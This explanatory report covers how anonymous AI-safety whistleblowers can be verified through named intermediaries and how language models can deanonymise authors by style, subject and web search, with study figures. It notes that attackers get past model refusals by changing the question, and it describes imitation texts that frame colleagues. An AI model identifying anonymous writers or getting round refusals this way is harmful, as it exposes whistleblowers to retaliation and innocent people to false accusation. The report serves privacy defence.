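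Anonymity therefore damages credibility much less when other people can check the claim. A developer can test the researcher's prompt in minutes, but the credibility of the tester's paper depends almost entirely on whether readers trust the tester.

### What readers could check in two real cases

Readers of the "Right to Warn" letter could look up its seven named signatories and judge its argument about whistleblower law for themselves. They couldn't confirm who the six anonymous signatories were or where they worked, so they had to trust the named ones about that.

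The later dispute over Google's confidentiality agreements was easier to check. Andreas Kirsch had posted the clause under his own name, and Google's promise not to enforce it is strong evidence that it was real. But readers had to rely on the Washington Post to verify that dozens of current employees had objected internally, and to judge what the two who spoke anonymously really knew.

The unnamed employees still added something important, because Kirsch could speak only as a former employee. But what they said was much more credible because a named person had already published the wording. If they had posted the same complaint from new accounts, with no document or newspaper to support it, Google might well have ignored it.

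### Procedures that depend on names

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie argues that the members of an ECAISA committee, who sign its public log, will reason more carefully and keep better records if their reputations are at stake. When a claim will be used to justify deploying a system, the chair must also attest that the committee completed its assessment in good faith.

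All of this can work without the public knowing who wrote the paper. But the code requires the principal investigator to sign too. An investigator who wants to stay anonymous could let the other members sign and state that they know who the investigator is. This would break the code as written but keep most of the benefit, because critics would still have someone to question. The signatories could defend the decision to withhold material, but might not be able to answer questions about the experiments.

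ECAISA also asks authors to disclose their funding and any special access to a model, and this requirement is harder to get around. If the researcher writes "I tested this model internally, two weeks before release", the company may have only a dozen people to suspect. It would be safer for the researcher to give the reviewers the exact details of the access and describe it more vaguely in public.

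Developers who receive a flaw report also need someone who can answer questions about it, although CERT/CC can pass messages between them and an anonymous author. Double-blind review doesn't have to stop authors from warning people about a flaw. For example, IMC's *Paper Anonymity*, the rules of an internet measurement conference, strongly discouraged authors from publicising papers under review but made an exception for publicity in the public interest, such as responsible disclosure.

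### A trusted intermediary

When readers can't check a claim themselves, the best compromise is often a trusted intermediary who knows the author's identity, examines the evidence and vouches for it publicly under their own name. A journal editor can do part of this job, but the Alder tester needs someone who will look closely at the evidence, such as a professor or a researcher at a safety institute.

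The tester and the intermediary should agree on terms before the tester gives a name. The intermediary should say who else will know it, what records they will keep, and what they will do if a court asks for those records. Both should also talk to a lawyer before any confidential document changes hands, because the intermediary could face legal trouble too.

The intermediary then confirms the tester's identity and job, and compares the internal schedule with Alder's public statements. A second insider could confirm the story, but approaching one might expose the tester. The intermediary could publish a statement with the paper:

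> I know who wrote this paper, and I have confirmed that they were in a position to know what it describes. I have seen an internal schedule that marks the tests as skipped, and its dates match Alder's public statements. I couldn't find out why the tests were skipped. The author says they have no financial interest in Alder's competitors, but I haven't been able to check this. I have never worked for Alder or taken money from it. Please send questions and corrections to me.

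The statement leaves out the author's job title and how they got the schedule, since either might be enough for Alder to identify them.

Suppose intermediaries check all 36 anonymous papers in the invented example. They reject 14 of the 16 false ones and, by mistake, 2 of the 20 true ones. Of the 20 papers left, 18 (90%) are true, compared with 75% of signed papers, and the public still learns of three times as many real failures. This assumes that all 20 honest authors find an intermediary they trust. If only half of them do, 9 true papers get through, which is still more than the 6 that people would have signed.

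An intermediary can be fooled, because a schedule is easy to forge and even a work email address isn't solid proof of identity. In each of 94 cases of fake reviewer profiles on OpenReview, the person behind the profile had confirmed the email address. It is better to ask for several kinds of evidence, including answers an outsider would be unlikely to know.

An intermediary can also expose the name by accident. In November 2025, people used a bug in OpenReview to collect the details of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of that year's total, and spread them online. ICLR reported that OpenReview fixed the bug about an hour after learning of it, but that people may already have been exploiting it for more than two weeks. Outsiders harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. A careful individual, especially one who keeps nothing in writing, is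 a smaller target than a conference website but probably has worse computer security.

Courts often can't make lawyers reveal what clients told them in confidence, but that protection doesn't always cover the client's name. An author considering a lawyer as a safer choice should first ask whether their name would be protected.

An intermediary who can easily verify the author's story may also make the author easier to identify. If the intermediary is a professor known to have only two former students at Alder, the company will suspect those two first. Someone without such connections is safer but will find it harder to verify the story. An intermediary may also have a conflict of interest, for example if Alder funds their research, so the statement should disclose any connection to the company.

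If the intermediary later dies or loses interest, nobody can answer questions or pass on corrections. Naming a deputy would help, but one more person would then know the secret.

Finally, an intermediary can write a separate paper about what they checked themselves, but they can't get round arXiv's rules by posting the original paper as their own work. A separate paper would work well for the dangerous prompt, because a named researcher could rerun the tests on the public model, report the flaw to the company and publish their own results without the prompt. Readers wouldn't have to trust the person who found the flaw. The finder would have to give up most of the credit and shouldn't write any of the new paper, because the named researcher would otherwise be hiding a co-author.

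## How well anonymity holds

Even if an intermediary never reveals the Alder tester's name, somebody may still work out who wrote the paper, which is called deanonymisation. AI models made this much easier in 2026, because anyone can now paste an unsigned text into a commercial model and ask who wrote it. The accuracy of the answer varies by author, from usually right to almost always wrong.

An employer can also check who opened the files the paper relies on. Changing the paper's wording may defeat the first method, but not this one.

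### What gives an author away

| Clue | Example | Who can use it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Long sentences, British spelling, a favourite phrase | Anyone with other writing by the author, or a model trained on it | Rewriting |
| Subject | An unusual pair of interests, or an opinion few people hold | Anyone who knows the field | Cutting what the argument doesn't need |
| Self-citation | Four references to the same little-read author | Any reader | Citing only what a stranger would cite |
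| Facts few people knew | A manager's remark in a small meeting | Mainly the employer | Using public or widely known facts |
| File metadata | The author's name in a document's properties | Anyone who gets the file | Copying the plain text into a new file and checking its properties |
| Accounts and timing | A login from home, or a post an hour after a meeting | The website, the email provider, the employer | Separate accounts, personal devices and a delay |

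Style is probably the hardest of these to control, because people don't notice most of their own habits. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an AI agent that measures some of these habits, such as variety of vocabulary, sentence length and amount of punctuation. When the agent had to decide whether a particular journalist wrote an article, vocabulary was the most useful single group of measures, but using all the groups together worked better.

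Clues that seem harmless separately can identify someone together. One peer reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* wrote "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher", took a specialist's view of how economic growth affects wellbeing, and used British spelling. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer from these clues.

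### What an employer's records add

A person or model can recognise somebody's writing only if they have seen other writing by them. An employer can use its access records to identify a tester who has never published anything.

Suppose 45 people at Alder opened the internal schedule before the tester's paper appeared, and 9 of them made a copy. The paper also describes a meeting that 3 of those 9 attended. Alder has three suspects, however well the tester disguised their writing style. It would have had nine if the paper had left out the meeting. The company could narrow the list further if it had given each team a slightly different version of the schedule and the paper quoted the schedule word for word.

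An employer can also combine these records with a comparison of writing style. It probably has hundreds of emails and documents by each suspect, and Zhang and Zhang found that more samples made their agent much better at identifying an author. They measured this with F1, which combines how many of an author's articles the agent finds with how often its identifications are right. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.5 in the test with one suspected author. The agent scored 0.67 with 10 earlier articles by that author and 0.83 with 500, with most of the gain coming from the first 300.

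The agent did worse with more suspected authors, scoring 0.60 with three and 0.36 with ten. Access records are therefore useful to an employer even when they can't identify the author, since they shorten the list of suspects. These tests compared news articles with other news articles, and comparing a white paper with office emails may well be harder.

### Naming the author of a single text

In November 2026, Desai and colleagues reported what models could do without any of this help. They gave each model one text and asked who wrote it. The model couldn't search the web and had no list of candidates or other writing samples. The prompt told it to list its evidence, name an author and state its confidence, and to give its best answer even if it was unsure.

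The study used 18,677 texts of six kinds. Claude Fable 5.2 did best on every kind, ahead of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier.

| Kind of text | Number | Fable 5.2 correct | Opus 5.5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference | 15,136 | 55% | 49% |
| Other unpublished reviews, by six researchers | 398 | 56% | 41% |
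| New arXiv papers on language technology | 120 | 46% | 35% |
| Stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32% | 20% |
| Reddit comments of at least 200 words | 1,258 | 31% | 17% |
| Published peer reviews | 1,559 | 21% | 15% |

For the papers, a model only had to name one co-author to be counted as right. A commercial detector classed 30 of the 120 papers as AI-written, and Fable 5.2 identified a co-author for 57% of the other 90. It identified the reviewer for only 3.5% of the published reviews that the detector classed as AI-written, which partly explains the low figure in the last row.

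The ICML result is the most relevant to AI safety because the reviewers were machine learning researchers. Fable 5.2's accuracy was 55%, or 50% if the name had to match exactly. There were 3,342 reviewers, so someone guessing at random from the full list would have been right about once in 3,000 tries.

A model might do well on such a test because its training data included the text with the author's name attached. Desai and colleagues ruled this out in two ways. The conference never published the ICML reviews or their writers' names. One member of the team, a former programme co-chair of the conference, ran that part alone under ethics approval and sent the models only the text. For the public material, the team used texts that appeared online after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

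The second method ensures that Opus 5.5 hadn't seen the texts in training, but this is slightly less certain for Fable 5.2, which came out about ten days after the team finished collecting them. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the end of Fable 5.2's training data, but developers sometimes use newer material in later stages of training. Excluding all of Fable 5.2's results on public texts would still leave those of Opus 5.5, which named the right Reddit user for 17% of comments it couldn't have seen.

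Self-citation makes identification much easier. Fable 5.2 identified 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work in the published reviews, and 17% of those who didn't. But only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, so removing self-citations would protect few people. Longer texts were also easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories.

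A model might also name a paper's author by knowing who works on the subject. To test this, the team took 34 papers that the detector classed as human-written and asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers for each, one junior and one senior. Given five keywords and asked who works on the problem, it named a co-author of 12% of the papers. With the title and abstract, it did so for 53%, so the subject alone was enough to identify a co-author of about half the papers. Given the full text and asked who wrote it, it named a co-author of 76%.

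For peer reviews, by contrast, Opus 5.5 named only 2% of the reviewers from the title and abstract of the paper under review, compared with 28% from the review itself. The team didn't run these checks on the ICML reviews, which would have needed further ethics approval, so nobody knows how much of the 55% came from style and how much from self-citations and opinions.

### Authors the models don't know

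A model can only name people it has learned about. Desai and colleagues gave models just a name or username and asked how familiar it was, on a scale from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, but correctly attributed 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed none of the 91 stories by writers it rated as unknown.

Fable 5.2 was also more likely to identify people who had written more publicly. It identified 2% of comments by Reddit users with no activity in that community over the past year, but 69% of those by users with more than 500 posts and comments there. It named the author of every story by a writer with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books, but of only 4% of stories by writers without a Goodreads profile.

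The likely explanation is that models learn a person's habits and interests from text in their training data. Outsiders can't inspect that data, so the evidence is indirect. For Reddit users, the familiarity rating predicted success better than how much they had posted. This fits the explanation, since developers don't train on every website equally.

Being little known protects an author only partly. When Fable 5.2 was allowed to reason for as long as possible, it named 8% of the Reddit users it had rated as unfamiliar. For those it had rated as a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38%. Someone determined to identify an author can pay for the extra reasoning.

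### Adding web search and lists of candidates

Someone determined to identify an author will also search the web. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested an AI agent that could do this. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They used a model to summarise each person's posts, removed names, usernames and personal links, and asked the agent to identify the person.

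The agent found 226 of them, a recall of 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, so its precision, the share of its names that were right, was 90%. It gave no answer in nearly all the other cases. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous users would be harder to find. They also tried the agent on scientists who had reason to expect privacy. Anthropic had published 125 interviews with these scientists after removing some identifying details, and 33 of them had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 people. The team checked the matches by hand and judged 9 to be right, but couldn't be certain.

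To test at a larger scale, the team built a second system that compares an account with a fixed pool of candidates. A model extracts facts such as location, job and interests from the account's posts. The system then searches the pool for similar profiles, and a stronger model evaluates the best matches. The system gives an answer only if its confidence score is high enough.

This system linked 45% of Hacker News users to the right LinkedIn profile at 99% precision. Without the reasoning step, it linked only 4%, and an older method that didn't use language models linked 0.1%. At the same precision, the system linked only 2.8% when it had to connect one person's comments in different film discussion groups on Reddit, where people reveal less about themselves.

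In these main tests, every account had a match in the pool. An outsider who finds an anonymous paper can't assume its author is in their pool of candidates. Alder's staff list is much closer to the test conditions, because if an insider wrote the paper, their name is on the list.

### Accusing the wrong person

Claude Fable 5.2's stated confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones, but relying on it can still lead to a false accusation. Of every 100 answers about the public texts in the study by Desai and colleagues, about 25 have a stated confidence of at least 25%, and 87% of those are right. That means about 22 name the author and 3 name somebody else. Only about 5 of the other 75 answers are right.

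| Answers that a reader believes | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 27 | 73 |
| Only the 25 with at least 25% confidence | 22 | 3 |

Anyone who trusts only the more confident answers will therefore accuse about one innocent person for every seven authors they correctly identify. A stricter threshold reduces false accusations, since only about 3 answers in 1,000 were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence.

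These rates depend on who wrote the texts. Lermen and colleagues expect their methods to identify fewer people in the real world than in their tests, but see no reason for a careful attacker to make more wrong guesses. If the number of wrong guesses also stays the same for Fable 5.2, then among 100 anonymous papers by people it has little information about, it might confidently name 1 author correctly and still name 3 incorrectly. Three out of four confident guesses would then be wrong, even though the model's confidence would look the same as before.

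A model may wrongly name well-known people more often than others, because it mostly recognises people with a large public record. It could easily attribute the Alder tester's paper to a better-known colleague who works on the same subject. Alder's managers would find this believable, since the colleague also knows about cyberattack tests.

Asking a model the same question again is a weak check on its answer. The team ran Fable 5.2 five times on each of 1,240 Reddit comments, and for 404 of them it gave the same answer every time. That answer was wrong for 94 of the 404, almost a quarter.

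Someone could also frame a colleague. Opus 5.5 wrote two imitation comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only the username and the community. It then tried to identify the writer of each imitation. It attributed at least one imitation to the imitated user for 74 (45%) of the 166 users that it knew well and had identified from their real comments. The test shows only that an imitation can mislead the model that wrote it, but an employer might well rely on that model.

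An intermediary who knows the real author can't easily help someone who is wrongly accused. If the intermediary denies the first three wrong guesses and then refuses to comment on the fourth, everyone will conclude that the fourth is right. Refusing to comment on any name from the start is safer, but it leaves innocent colleagues under suspicion. An employer should therefore treat a model's answer as a lead at most, and look for evidence that doesn't depend on style before acting against anyone.

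### What rewriting can hide

The obvious defence is to have an AI model rewrite the text. Desai and colleagues told Google's Gemini 4 Argon to make each author's style less identifiable while keeping the content and meaning. They made two rewrites of each text and averaged the results.

| Kind of text | Opus 5.5 correct before | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished reviews by six researchers | 41% | 16% |
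| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% |
| Published peer reviews | 21% | 15% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% |
| arXiv papers | 35% | 31% |

Rewriting removed well over half the risk for the unpublished reviews but hardly any for the papers, where it fell from 34.7% to 31.4%, a difference of four papers out of 118. This is probably because a rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves the research problem, the method and the citations. In the keyword test, the title and abstract were often enough to identify a co-author. When a paper has several authors, the model also has several chances to name one correctly. A review has one author and is mostly about somebody else's work, so style may make up more of the evidence.

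Rewriting protected well-known writers less. Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 32 out of 34 stories by people it knew very well, and still identified 27 or 28 after rewriting. The team didn't test rewriting on the ICML reviews or against Fable 5.2, which is better at identifying authors, so the figures in the table may overstate the protection.

Rewriting can work better than plain paraphrasing if it targets the habits that reveal the author. Zhang and Zhang had their agent explain why it recognised an author, then had a model rewrite the article using instructions based on that explanation. In the test with one suspected author, plain paraphrasing reduced the agent's score from 0.83 to 0.76, while guided rewriting reduced it to 0.56, close to guessing. When the agent had no suspect and could list three possible authors, its list included the real author for 16% of the original articles,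 3.5% of the paraphrased ones and 1.2% of those with guided rewriting.

These are good results, but the same agent gave the advice and then judged whether it had worked. A different model might detect habits that remained in the rewrite. Zhang and Zhang also used GPT-4.1, an April 2025 model far weaker than those Desai and colleagues tested. Their articles were news stories, which contain much less of an author's own research than technical papers do.

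Rewriting each text separately is also risky for someone who publishes several under one pseudonym. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) points out that small habits that survive every rewrite become visible when an attacker combines the texts. It cites earlier work on unmodified Reddit comments, in which an attacker's top eight candidates included the true author 2% of the time with one comment and 93% of the time with 16.

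Ma and colleagues address this by choosing the rewrites as a set. Their system first restates each text in less specific terms, then generates several versions of it. It picks the versions that make one half of the person's texts look less like the other half and more like other people's texts. They report that this makes accounts harder to link while keeping the general meaning and tone. They worked with forum posts, blogs and news, where less specific wording is often good enough.

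A rewrite meant to disguise the author's style usually isn't accurate enough for a technical paper. It might turn "184 of 200 attempts" into "nearly always", or replace a defined term with an everyday word that means something slightly different. In the Alder paper, changing "managers released the model without running the tests" to "the tests were incomplete" would make a different accusation. The tester has to compare every number, qualification and claim with the original, and correcting the errors may bring back some of the original wording.

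Sending the draft to an outside service creates another risk, because the company that runs the service receives the unpublished text and may record which account sent it. The risk is especially serious if the paper is about that company. A tester bound by a confidentiality agreement could also break it just by uploading the draft. A model that runs on the tester's own computer avoids these problems, though it may rewrite less well.

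Authors can learn something about their risk without uploading anything by asking a model how familiar it is with their name. They should be careful about testing the draft itself. In an early run, a coding tool passed the account holder's email address to the model, which quoted it when asked who wrote that person's text. Such a result doesn't show what a stranger would find.

Authors can't count on models to refuse to identify them. When Desai and colleagues used the ordinary programming interface, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused on fewer than 2% of texts. Through Anthropic's coding tool, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, which suggests that developers could make refusals more common. But an attacker can use the programming interface instead or change the question. Zhang and Zhang found that a model that rejected an open request to deanonymise an article's author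 would often compare the article's style with that of known authors.

Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing. They decided to publish because anyone could already use public models to identify anonymous writers, and many of those writers didn't know about the danger.

### What authors can expect

A researcher with years of papers and forum posts should assume that strangers can identify them from a single long text on their usual subject. Deleting the old posts won't help against models already trained on them. Rewriting may protect a short comment on somebody else's work, but it will probably fail for a paper about the researcher's own ideas. They should publish such a paper anonymously only if they could cope with being identified. Otherwise, they should let another researcher confirm the finding independently and publish it.

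An author with no public record is much harder for strangers to identify. If the Alder tester has never published anything, a model that reads the paper has almost nothing to link it to. The main danger is the employer, which has the access records, the staff list and years of the tester's emails. Leaving out details that only a few colleagues knew will usually protect the tester more than disguising the prose.

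Neither author can assume that anonymity will last. By late 2026, a model could name the writers of more than half of the ICML reviews, which were written in 2020. An unknown author who becomes well known will also give later models plenty of signed writing to compare with the old anonymous paper. Anyone whose job or safety depends on anonymity should therefore consider whether they could accept being identified in five or ten years.
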